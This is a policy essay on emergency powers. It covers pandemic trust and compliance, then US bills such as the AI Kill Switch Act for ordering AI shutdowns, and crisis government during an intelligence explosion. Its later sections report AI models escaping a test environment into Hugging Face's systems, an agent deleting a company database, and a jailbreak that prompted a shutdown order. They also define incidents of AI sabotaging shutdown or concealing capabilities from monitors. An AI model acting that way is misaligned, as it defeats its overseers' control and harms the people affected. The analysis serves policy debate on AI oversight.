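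The pandemic is clearer evidence against the idea that emergency powers work like a ratchet. Governments dropped nearly all lockdowns, mask rules and travel bans within about three years. Some changes stayed, such as Medicare payments for video appointments, which Congress has extended several times, but patients wanted most of these. In at least 26 American states, legislators reduced the powers of health officials below what they had been before COVID-19.

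The cases suggest that persistence depends heavily on the kind of power:

| Kind of power | What usually happens | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rationing, price controls, lockdowns | Ends within a few years | Nearly everyone feels the cost |
| Surveillance and police powers | Often becomes permanent | Few people notice, and no one can show that the threat is over |
| Sanctions and border measures | Renewed for years | The cost falls mostly on foreigners, who cannot vote |
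| Taxes, payments and profitable holdings | Often stays in some form | Budgets and recipients depend on the money |

The last row includes the long conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The table shows tendencies drawn from a few well-known cases, and there are exceptions. For example, Congress ended the US government's collection of phone records in 2015.

### Rozenshtein's permanent emergency

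Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could make emergency government permanent. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Presidents have broad emergency powers, and courts usually defer to how they use them.
2. The real limit has been that emergencies were "rare and time limited".
3. AI helps attackers more than defenders, so the threat becomes continuous.
4. Surveillance built for one crisis stays in place and serves the next.

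He imagines a foreign government using AI to attack the power grid or the banks. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI systems start to monitor network traffic and screen payments. The attack is over in two days, but the monitoring continues.

Each step of his argument has problems. Four months after he gave it as a lecture, the Supreme Court's tariff ruling showed less deference than he expected. He calls past emergencies rare and short, but he also counts more than 40 that were still running, so some were already nearly permanent without AI. It is also uncertain whether AI favours attackers, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them.

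The fourth step is the weakest. Rozenshtein asserts without evidence that emergency infrastructure "never gets dismantled". His own conclusion includes a counterexample, the limits on government surveillance that followed Frank Church's investigation of the intelligence agencies in the 1970s. Another is the phone-records programme, which was replaced by a narrower one that the National Security Agency had also abandoned by 2019 because it caused too much trouble for too little intelligence.

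There is good evidence for a more modest claim, that such surveillance often stays. France kept its search powers, and Congress kept most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary ones. AI could make this more likely by reducing the staff that surveillance needs, a point Rozenshtein does not develop. The wartime price-control office needed tens of thousands of paid staff, so closing it saved money. Rozenshtein reports that one Pentagon AI programme lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. Closing a surveillance system with 20 staff would save very little, and fewer insiders could expose it, as Edward Snowden exposed the phone-records programme.

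Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could make declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. This would help, but a system for reading network traffic can keep running after a declaration lapses, so the law would also have to require officials to dismantle it.

### The work of winding down

Ending an emergency starts with repealing the orders made under it, which requires knowing what they are. Hungary's new government had only days to sort through its predecessor's decrees. A government can avoid this rush by keeping a public list of its orders from the start, with the legal basis and purpose of each. When the emergency ends, every order on the list could lapse after a short transition, perhaps 60 days, unless the legislature votes to keep it. The Title 42 case suggests that an agency should also be able to end an emergency measure by the same quick procedure it used to impose it.

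Deleting data is harder to verify. Singapore's government promised to use its COVID-19 contact-tracing app only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister admitted that the police could also obtain the data and had done so in a murder investigation. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police use to serious crimes. The government still shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the data, apart from the records in the murder case.

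With AI, deleting the original records may not be enough, because a model trained on them retains some of their information. Everalbum, a photo app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the company delete the resulting models as well as the pictures. A government that trained a surveillance model on emergency data would likewise need to delete both. It would also have to destroy any copy it had taken of a company's model weights, and the company would have trouble confirming that no other copy existed.

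Emergency contracts need their own end dates. A firm that runs an emergency system has an incentive to argue that the danger continues, and officials who have no staff to replace it will be inclined to agree. Limiting emergency contracts to a year, as US federal agencies generally must, forces officials to decide whether they still need the service and gives other firms a chance to bid.

The last job is to review what the government did. Canada's law requires an inquiry after every use of emergency powers, which is better than letting the ministers whose conduct is in question decide whether to hold one. Reviewers need records, which conflicts with the duty to delete data. The government can resolve most of this conflict by deleting the data it collected about people and keeping its own orders, internal advice and logs of who searched the data and why.

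Officials may prefer to destroy records of their decisions in an emergency. In 1943 the US Army burned copies of a general's report on the removal of Japanese Americans because it contradicted the government's claim of urgency. The researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the surviving copy in the National Archives in 1982, and it helped to overturn Fred Korematsu's conviction the following year.

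## Keeping public trust and compliance during and after a crisis

The US Army's false account of wartime urgency took about forty years to come out. Distrust that spreads during a crisis does harm much sooner, because most emergency orders work only if people obey without being forced. In England and Wales, nearly everyone who stayed at home under the COVID-19 rules did so without police forcing them to. Police issued roughly 120,000 fines under those rules in two years, or about one for every 500 people.

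People may obey an order because they trust the government that gives it, trust the experts who recommend it, or fear the threat. A government that has lost the public's trust can still get compliance from people who trust the experts or fear the threat. *Trust and Compliance with COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors during the Pandemic* (Ayalon, 2021) surveyed 376 Israelis during the country's second lockdown and found that the largest group distrusted the government but trusted science and their own doctors. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* compared societies around the world and reached the conclusion in its title. The researchers had expected this because political leaders usually lack the medical knowledge needed in a pandemic.

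Trust in government seems to help compliance even where few people have it. Saechang, Yu and Li (2021), in *Public Trust and Policy Compliance during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied Thailand, which contained its early outbreak although Thais generally had little trust in their government. Those who did trust it were more likely to take precautions.

### Trust and movement in Europe

Surveys like these rely on people to describe their own behaviour honestly. Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, instead used Google phone location data for 233 regions in 19 European countries between mid-February and early April 2020. They measured trust with a 2016 survey that asked people to rate their country's politicians from 0 to 10, so the handling of the pandemic could not have affected the answers. They then checked whether movement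 fell more in high-trust regions once lockdowns began in mid-March, after accounting for local unemployment, population density and the previous day's deaths.

During lockdowns, one standard deviation more trust was associated with 1.8% to 2.6% less movement for shopping and leisure. Trips to grocery shops and pharmacies, which were still allowed, showed no such difference, which makes it more plausible that the gap came from people obeying the rules. The gap also widened as the rules got stricter.

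But the effect is small, at less than one percentage point of normal movement, when lockdowns had cut shopping and leisure trips by more than half in much of Europe. People in low-trust regions mostly complied too. Because infections multiply, Bargain and Aminjonov estimate that even this difference could have meant about 4,400 fewer deaths by mid-April, out of roughly 90,000, but they call the calculation "purely indicative". Fear had a separate effect, as people generally moved less after a day with more deaths.

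Distrust could make people more careful if they think the government is too incompetent to protect them. Bargain and Aminjonov report no sign of this under mild rules, though one of their two estimates is in that direction.

### How long the early support lasted

Governments often become more popular when a crisis starts, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* reports that in Sweden, trust in institutions rose even among people whose politics were far from those of the ruling parties. But *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* describes a "boom‐and‐bust cycle" in the research on political trust during the pandemic.

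In England, the boost to public confidence lasted about seven weeks. A large University College London survey asked people to rate their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. Confidence rose as the lockdown began in late March 2020 and stood at about five. It fell to around four after the prime minister announced on May 10 that England would start to reopen, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *More than half of young adults not ‘strictly’ sticking to lockdown guidelines*.

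On May 22, newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior adviser, had travelled 420 km to a family estate during the lockdown with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Other officials caught breaking the rules had apologised and resigned. Scotland's chief medical officer, for example, had stepped down in April over trips to her second home. Cummings denied breaking the rules and kept his job.

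*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) analysed 220,755 responses to the same survey from 40,597 people. Confidence in the government fell by 0.4 points in England in four days (City AM, *Dominic Cummings’ lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response*) and had not recovered by mid-June. People in Scotland and Wales, who were rating their own governments, showed no similar drop, and confidence in the health service did not fall. General gloom about the pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in England.

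The scandal still caused a smaller drop than the full-point decline before it. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) thought the scandal might have been a "last straw" for people who already felt that the rules suited the rich.

The evidence that it changed behaviour is weaker. Fancourt and colleagues found that adherence fell faster in England than in Scotland and Wales over the next three weeks. But adherence was already falling, and England was relaxing its rules sooner, which may have made people less careful. In the week the story broke, the share of adults who said they followed the rules completely had dropped from an average of 70% to just over 50%, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Just over half of adults ‘strictly’ sticking to lockdown guidelines*.

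### Whether people get tired of complying

Before the first British lockdown, officials worried that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. Many behavioural scientists objected that nobody had good evidence for this "behavioural fatigue".

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, tracked compliance using surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries. They compared each later period with the first month of restrictions and allowed for changes in how strict the rules were. On a five-point scale, people's avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points after five to six months, and their avoidance of going out by 0.54. Both then recovered slightly. Phone data from 124 countries showed the same pattern. Mask wearing, by contrast, had risen by almost one point after seven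 to eight months, partly because masks were scarce at first.

People did comply less over time, but mainly with the most burdensome measures, and the decline slowed. This gives little support to the idea that governments should have delayed lockdowns to preserve public patience. Distancing also fell less in countries where people trust each other more. The study cannot show why compliance fell. Weariness may be one reason, since *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* found in an experiment with 1,584 people that weariness lowers the intention to comply. But people may also have learned which activities were risky, or run short of money.

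How long a restriction lasts may affect public acceptance more than how much it covers. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people's acceptance of a lockdown fell mainly with its length and depended much less on its extent. Even when people support a measure, practical obstacles can stop them from complying, and a 2025 study, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, concludes that governments need to deal with these obstacles too. For example, someone who supports self-isolation but would lose a week's wages by doing it may go to work anyway.

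### The political aftermath

Some of the damage to trust may last for decades. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2024) matched epidemics since 1970 with Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries, taken before COVID-19. People who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in political leaders and institutions later in life. In an early version of the paper, quoted in The Day's *Studies*, people with the highest exposure were 5.1 percentage points less likely than people with none to have confidence in the national government, and 7.2 points less likely to think elections were honest. The typical effect is smaller, because these figures compare the two extremes of exposure.

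The loss of trust extended to public health systems but not to most other institutions, and it was largest where the government had been weak. *The political scar of epidemics*, from the London School of Economics, describes a possible loop in which distrust makes an epidemic harder to contain, and the failure to contain it creates more distrust.

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) collected the results of 827 elections in 20 advanced democracies from 1870 to 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, the far-right vote share rose by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 6% of the vote to about 8%. Government majorities shrank and street protests more than doubled. Most of these effects had faded after ten years, according to their summary of the paper, *The political aftermath of financial crises*.

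They found nothing similar after ordinary recessions, or even after severe slumps without a banking crisis. One of their explanations is that voters see a financial crisis as an "inexcusable" result of bad policy and favouritism, and then watch the government rescue the banks. If that is right, the aftermath depends on whom people blame and who gets help, as well as how much they suffer. Giving pandemic contracts to politically connected suppliers, as Britain did, risks the same resentment.

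Americans have lost some confidence in scientists since the COVID-19 pandemic began, and most of the loss was among Republicans. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023 and has since stayed near three-quarters. Among Republicans, it fell from 85% to 66% by late 2024, compared with a drop from 91% to 88% among Democrats.

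### Wrong facts or hidden value choices

One explanation is that experts were wrong or overconfident. US health officials told the public not to buy masks in February 2020, then to cover their faces in April. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and withdrew the authorization within three months. In March 2021 the head of the CDC said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", which soon proved false. The main epidemic models assumed that compliance would stay constant, according to *Flagging vs rising adherence* by Petherick's team.

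The other explanation is that officials presented value choices as technical ones. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure prevents, but they have no special knowledge of how much schooling is worth giving up to prevent them. British ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science". Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health during the pandemic, admitted in 2023 that public health officials had attached "infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life" and none to the disruption. The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee make both complaints in *In Covid's Wake* (2025), and add that experts who questioned the restrictions met hostility rather than proper debate.

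Research on past epidemics favours the first explanation, because trust fell most under governments that handled the epidemics badly. The split between American parties over trust in scientists favours the second. Everyone heard the same wrong statements about masks and vaccines, so errors alone should have reduced trust in both parties. But the split may also have arisen because Republican politicians attacked health officials and their voters listened.

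The two problems probably also make each other worse. If a minister says that science requires closing schools, a parent who disagrees about the trade-off is in effect told that objecting means rejecting the science.

### What officials can do about it

Publishing uncertainty reduces trust less than officials tend to fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a range around a number only slightly reduced people's trust in it, while vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested messages about a hypothetical vaccine in Denmark and the United States and found that openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. An official who needs immediate compliance may therefore be tempted to hide the drawbacks, but people will then trust officials less in the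 next emergency.

Officials should admit reversals and explain what changed. In March 2021, German Chancellor Angela Merkel cancelled an Easter lockdown a day after announcing it and said the mistake was hers alone. Opponents will exploit such an admission, but they would have noticed the reversal anyway.

Holding officials to the same rules as the public is the least demanding of these choices, since it only requires a government to quickly remove an official who breaks them, even a useful one. The Cummings affair is unusually good evidence for doing so.

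Getting elected officials to take responsibility for value choices is harder, because ministers like to share the blame. Advisers could publish two or three options with the likely deaths, costs and lost schooling for each, and the minister could then explain the government's choice. Voters who dislike the choice can vote against the minister and still trust the advisers.

### Whom the public trusts on AI

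Americans want the government to control AI but doubt that it can. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system. But *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A poll by Fathom (2025), an AI-policy nonprofit, even put technology companies ahead of the government.

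| Poll | Question | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Trusted to govern AI | 35% | 50% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in them on AI | 67% | 59% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Should have the final say on safety | 49% | 16% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Trusted more to judge whether a model is safe | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

These results conflict less than they seem to. People can think a government should have a power and still expect it to use that power badly. Many also have no settled view. In Verasight's poll, conducted on June 18 and 19 while Anthropic's models were offline, 56% of respondents said they did not know enough to judge who was right about the model's safety.

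Trust in the government on AI also depends on which party is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share of Republicans without confidence in the government on AI fell from 70% to 61% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of the 2,140 adults polled in September trust neither party to handle AI well.

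An order to stop using a popular AI system would not depend on public compliance the way a lockdown does, at least if the model is closed. The company can turn off its servers without users' agreement, as happened with Fable in June. But that was an easier test than shutting down ChatGPT would be, because in February 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and only 6% used Anthropic's Claude. Many people also rely on chatbots for work, with 38% of workers using one for their jobs. People who lost a tool like that would probably switch to a rival within the hour. That helps if the danger is specific to one model, but it defeats the order if rival models are dangerous too.

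An order to stop using a model with published weights would work much like a lockdown, because everyone running a copy at home or at work would have to decide to comply. Fear would not motivate everyone equally. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. The pandemic evidence suggests that people would comply best if the order was short and a safe substitute made stopping as easy as wearing a mask. If the German experiment is a guide, people might comply better with a broad order lasting two weeks than with a narrow one lasting six months.

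The government would also do better to let independent experts explain the danger. In Fathom's poll, 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, more than trusted either the government or the companies, and support was similar in both parties. In June officials published no test results, so most of the outside experts the public heard from were asking the government to lift the order.

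## Checking a proposed AI emergency law: the AI Kill Switch Act

In June the US government used an export law against Fable because it had no law written for shutting down an AI model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create one. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown.

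Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills expire, but that looks unlikely. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and Lieu's bill has not even cleared committee. If it is reintroduced, its chances may improve in January, when Democrats take over the House and Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking member of their leadership.

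### What the bill would allow

The bill covers a company that offers an AI system to outsiders through an online service and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

These tests spare small firms, but the revenue test, read literally, also excludes any model in its first calendar year. This is a problem because companies replace their models often. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. A court might avoid this result by treating all versions of Claude as one system. The Department of Homeland Security could also settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. But the department would then help decide who is subject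 to its own emergency power.

The secretary can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
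- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

Only the second kind requires harm. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition does not require risk. An August article, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire database while trying to fix a login problem. That would arguably qualify as loss of control, even though it was hardly a national emergency, however disastrous for the company. The bill's examples of loss of control are more serious, such as a system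 gaining access to its own weights, but the definition is not limited to them.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident and can range from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. Officials must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the general rules on shutdown capability, but the secretary does not have to consider it when issuing an order, even if a hospital relies on the system.

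The company then has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The court has no deadline to decide, and in the Pentagon case it took 200 days to reach a final ruling.

After a hearing, a company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. A full year of penalties would come to a little over $7 billion, which would be painful but possibly affordable for a company the size of OpenAI.

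### What the text leaves out

Orders under the bill have no expiry date, so a shutdown could continue indefinitely. A national emergency, by contrast, needs a yearly notice to continue. The secretary does not have to lift an order once the company has fixed the fault, or tell the company what would count as fixing it.

The secretary must send Congress a report on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to publish the order or the reasons for it. Neither house of Congress votes at any stage. The power has no sunset clause, so every later secretary would also have it.

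The bill would still improve on the June letter to Anthropic. It provides a way to appeal and a standard of proportionality, and Congress would eventually get a report.

### Whether it covers the two incidents behind it

Lieu's office claimed in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", referring to the June export order and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The bill's text may not cover either incident.

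The timing helps explain why the bill fits the OpenAI incident poorly. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause on July 21.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes an OpenAI statement that the incident happened "during an internal evaluation". OpenAI could therefore argue that this was structured testing and does not count. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models broke out of it. This is a good answer for red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead.

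OpenAI would have other arguments too. Broadband Breakfast notes that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The models were also trying to pass a test that OpenAI set them, or as Lieu put it, "just trying to finish" their homework, so a lawyer could say that OpenAI intended the goal but failed to foresee the method. The government might win these arguments, but it would have to make them during an emergency.

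Some kind of testing exclusion makes sense, because developers run these tests to provoke bad behaviour and would run fewer of them if every success could lead to a shutdown order. But Lieu writes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models got into outside systems during tests. An exclusion this broad could cover many of the incidents that worry him most.

The jailbreak that led to the June order almost certainly would not count under the bill. Nobody was known to have done any damage with it. A model that obeys a malicious user is pursuing the user's goal, and it has not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. The Amazon researchers who found the jailbreak were also looking for flaws, which is probably red-teaming. The secretary would have to wait for an attack, or the Commerce Department could use export law again, since the bill leaves that power in place.

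Some supporters describe a broader power than the one in the text. In the press release, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" appear in the bill only in a passage on what officials should consider when they write the general rules. The secretary can use the emergency power only after an incident has happened. This protects companies from a secretary who invents a threat, but it also prevents the secretary from acting on a real threat before it causes an incident.

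### Models that never leave the company

The bill appears not to cover a model that its developer uses only internally, because it applies only to companies that make the system available to a third party. The secretary could try to extend the definitions in the yearly update, but the developer would argue that this goes beyond updating them, and might win under recent Supreme Court rulings.

This would be the bill's most serious gap in an intelligence explosion. Developers would use the systems that speed up AI research internally, and might not release the best ones for months. By the time a model had gone on sale and earned $500 million in a calendar year, its successors could already have replaced it.

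### Two rival bills

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have a more carefully drafted emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Most of that bill concerns routine oversight, such as published safety plans and outside audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it on July 23, the same day as Lieu's. Its emergency section differs from his on nearly every point:

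| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | A present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Internal models | Apparently not covered | Covered, even during development |
| Expiry of orders | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
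| Notice to Congress | No deadline | Within 3 days |
| Publication | Not required | Final orders, with redactions |
| Lifting an order | No rule | Required once the company meets criteria stated in the order |
| Going to court | At once | Only after a final order |
| Vote in Congress | None | None |
| Sunset for the power | None | None |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can issue a provisional order before completing a formal finding, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The company has ten days to request a hearing, which the department must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding, and each 90-day renewal requires a new one based on current facts. The secretary can renew an order any number of times, but the need for fresh evidence makes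 it harder to renew than a national emergency.

The FRONTIER Act's worst feature is that no judge could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The secretary could keep a model offline for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. The June order lasted only 18 days, so under this rule Anthropic could not have challenged the evidence for it. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits the abuse, but a company could still lose customers to a competitor during those 45 days.

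The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill has no such rule, so officials who found its procedure inconvenient could use another law. But whether the FRONTIER Act's rule applied would depend on the reason officials gave. Commerce Secretary Lutnick referred to foreign military intelligence in his June letter, and a future secretary could say that this is a different concern from catastrophic risk.

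The FRONTIER Act is still changing. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules because of the OpenAI incident. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Under an outline Trahan published on November 19, states could keep stricter rules, but she and Obernolte had not released a revised text by late November.

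The two sponsors had earlier circulated a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but opposes passing it as written because it would block too many state laws. The draft is weak as an emergency law because its main provisions on catastrophic risk, as Bullock lists them, include incident reports and outside audits but no power to take a model offline. Bullock also finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate.

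The expiry date in the Great American AI Act applies to its block on state laws, which would end after three years, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. The states would then get their powers back automatically. A company under a shutdown order would benefit from a similar automatic expiry, but Lieu's bill does not include one.

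The draft would also provide $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. Bullock argues that the government should start building expertise before it is needed, because this takes longer than a few months. Lieu's bill provides no money, but without good testers the secretary would have to rely on the companies or their competitors to judge whether an order was necessary.

### The case for the bill and the case against

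Lieu's best argument is that the government will act in an AI emergency whether or not Congress has prepared for one. In June, he writes, officials could choose only between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He compares his bill to the laws that let agencies recall contaminated food and defective cars. The comparison supports having such a power, but federal car-safety officials must let the manufacturer present its case before they order a recall, and Lieu's bill requires no such hearing. There might not be time for one before shutting down a runaway AI system, but the government should then hold it soon afterwards.

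Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. This requirement is the easiest part of the bill to defend, since it gives officials little power and would be useful to the companies. The poll does not show that voters also want the secretary to be able to order a shutdown on these terms.

People worried about catastrophic risks can object that the bill acts too late and does not cover internal models. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, supports the bill but says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction.

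People worried about government power have the opposite complaint, that a secretary who wanted to punish a company could search for some minor unintended behaviour and call it a loss of control. The fear is realistic because a federal judge found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The company could argue before the D.C. Circuit that a shutdown was disproportionate, but that court readily accepted the Pentagon's "clean break" with Anthropic.

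### Amendments and their cost in speed

Most of the gaps could be closed without delaying the first order by an hour, because the missing safeguards would apply afterwards:

| Gap | Possible amendment | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry for orders | Orders lapse after 30 days unless the secretary makes a new written finding | None at first, then some staff time each month |
| No deadline for the report | Three days, as in the FRONTIER Act | None |
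| No deadline for judges | A ruling within 14 days on whether to suspend the order | None for officials, but judges would have less time to study the evidence |
| No sunset | The power ends after three years unless Congress renews it | None, unless it lapses during a crisis |
| Tests excluded | Exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test environment | None |
| Internal models missing | Cover any model above the computing threshold, sold or not | None, but officials must know that the model exists |
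| Slow incident reports | 72 hours instead of the bill's 15 days | Officials could act sooner |
| Loss of control too broad | Require serious harm or a credible risk of it | Perhaps several hours to assess the danger |
| Only past incidents count | Add imminent incidents, with written evidence | Perhaps a day to test the model |

A vote in Congress is harder to add. After *Chadha*, Congress could not cancel an order by its own vote, but it could make any order lapse after, say, 90 days unless both houses passed a law to extend it. This would not slow the secretary down, but a necessary order might lapse because Congress was busy or divided. Members of Congress are also poorly placed to judge whether one company's model is safe, and that company and its competitors would lobby them heavily. Congress would do better to vote every three years on whether to keep the power, and to leave individual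 orders to the courts.

The last amendment in the table would do the most to make the law useful, but it is also the most dangerous. It would have let the secretary act on a jailbreak like the one in June before anyone used it. It would also let the secretary shut down a model because of a prediction that later proved wrong, so Congress should add this power only together with the expiry date and the deadline for judges. If waiting a day for tests would be too dangerous, the secretary could act on the available evidence and be required to finish the tests within a week or lift the order.

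## Whether crisis government suited to an intelligence explosion would endanger checks and balances

The safeguards suggested above for the AI Kill Switch Act would give judges two weeks to rule on an order and Congress three years to reconsider the power. Those intervals are short by legal standards but could be far too long in an intelligence explosion. One response would be crisis government, in which the executive makes most of the important decisions alone for as long as the explosion lasts, and courts and legislatures review them later or not at all.

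Posner and Vermeule's view that only the executive can manage a crisis would support crisis government during an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raises the option in Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* and calls it extremely dangerous. But he thinks there is about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years, and that democracies in their current form are too slow to cope with one.

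### The case for letting the executive decide

The case for crisis government rests mostly on how little time people would have to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a compressed century in which events come ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. People would not think any faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

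Legislatures would fall even further behind. The US National Emergencies Act gives a committee and then the full house a total of 18 days to bring a resolution to a vote. If events moved at ten times the usual pace, as much would happen in those 18 days as now happens in six months.

Some mistakes would also be permanent. A legislature that acts late can usually repair part of the damage, but it cannot recall published model weights or make people forget how to build a new weapon.

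Secrecy is another reason crisis government could endanger checks and balances. Davidson worries most about AI that improves its own software, because this needs no new chips or data centres and so might go unnoticed outside the company. Officials who did find out would have good reason to tell very few people, since foreign spies could learn from a public debate which company to steal from.

The Cuban missile crisis offers less support for crisis government than it seems to. Kennedy decided on the blockade with a small group of advisers and told congressional leaders about two hours before he announced it on television, so Congress had not slowed him down. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A tenfold speed-up would therefore leave the president and his advisers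 less time to deliberate, and emergency powers could not restore that time.

Legislatures can also move faster than the American procedure suggests. South Korea's assembly ended martial law in about two and a half hours, which would feel like a day at the faster pace. Britain's Parliament passed its steel law in a day. Lack of time is a good reason to let the executive act first, but a much weaker reason to stop others from reviewing what it did.

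### How quickly legal deadlines go out of date

The best recent measurement of how fast AI is improving at AI research is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). It gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip. *TasteVal* also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

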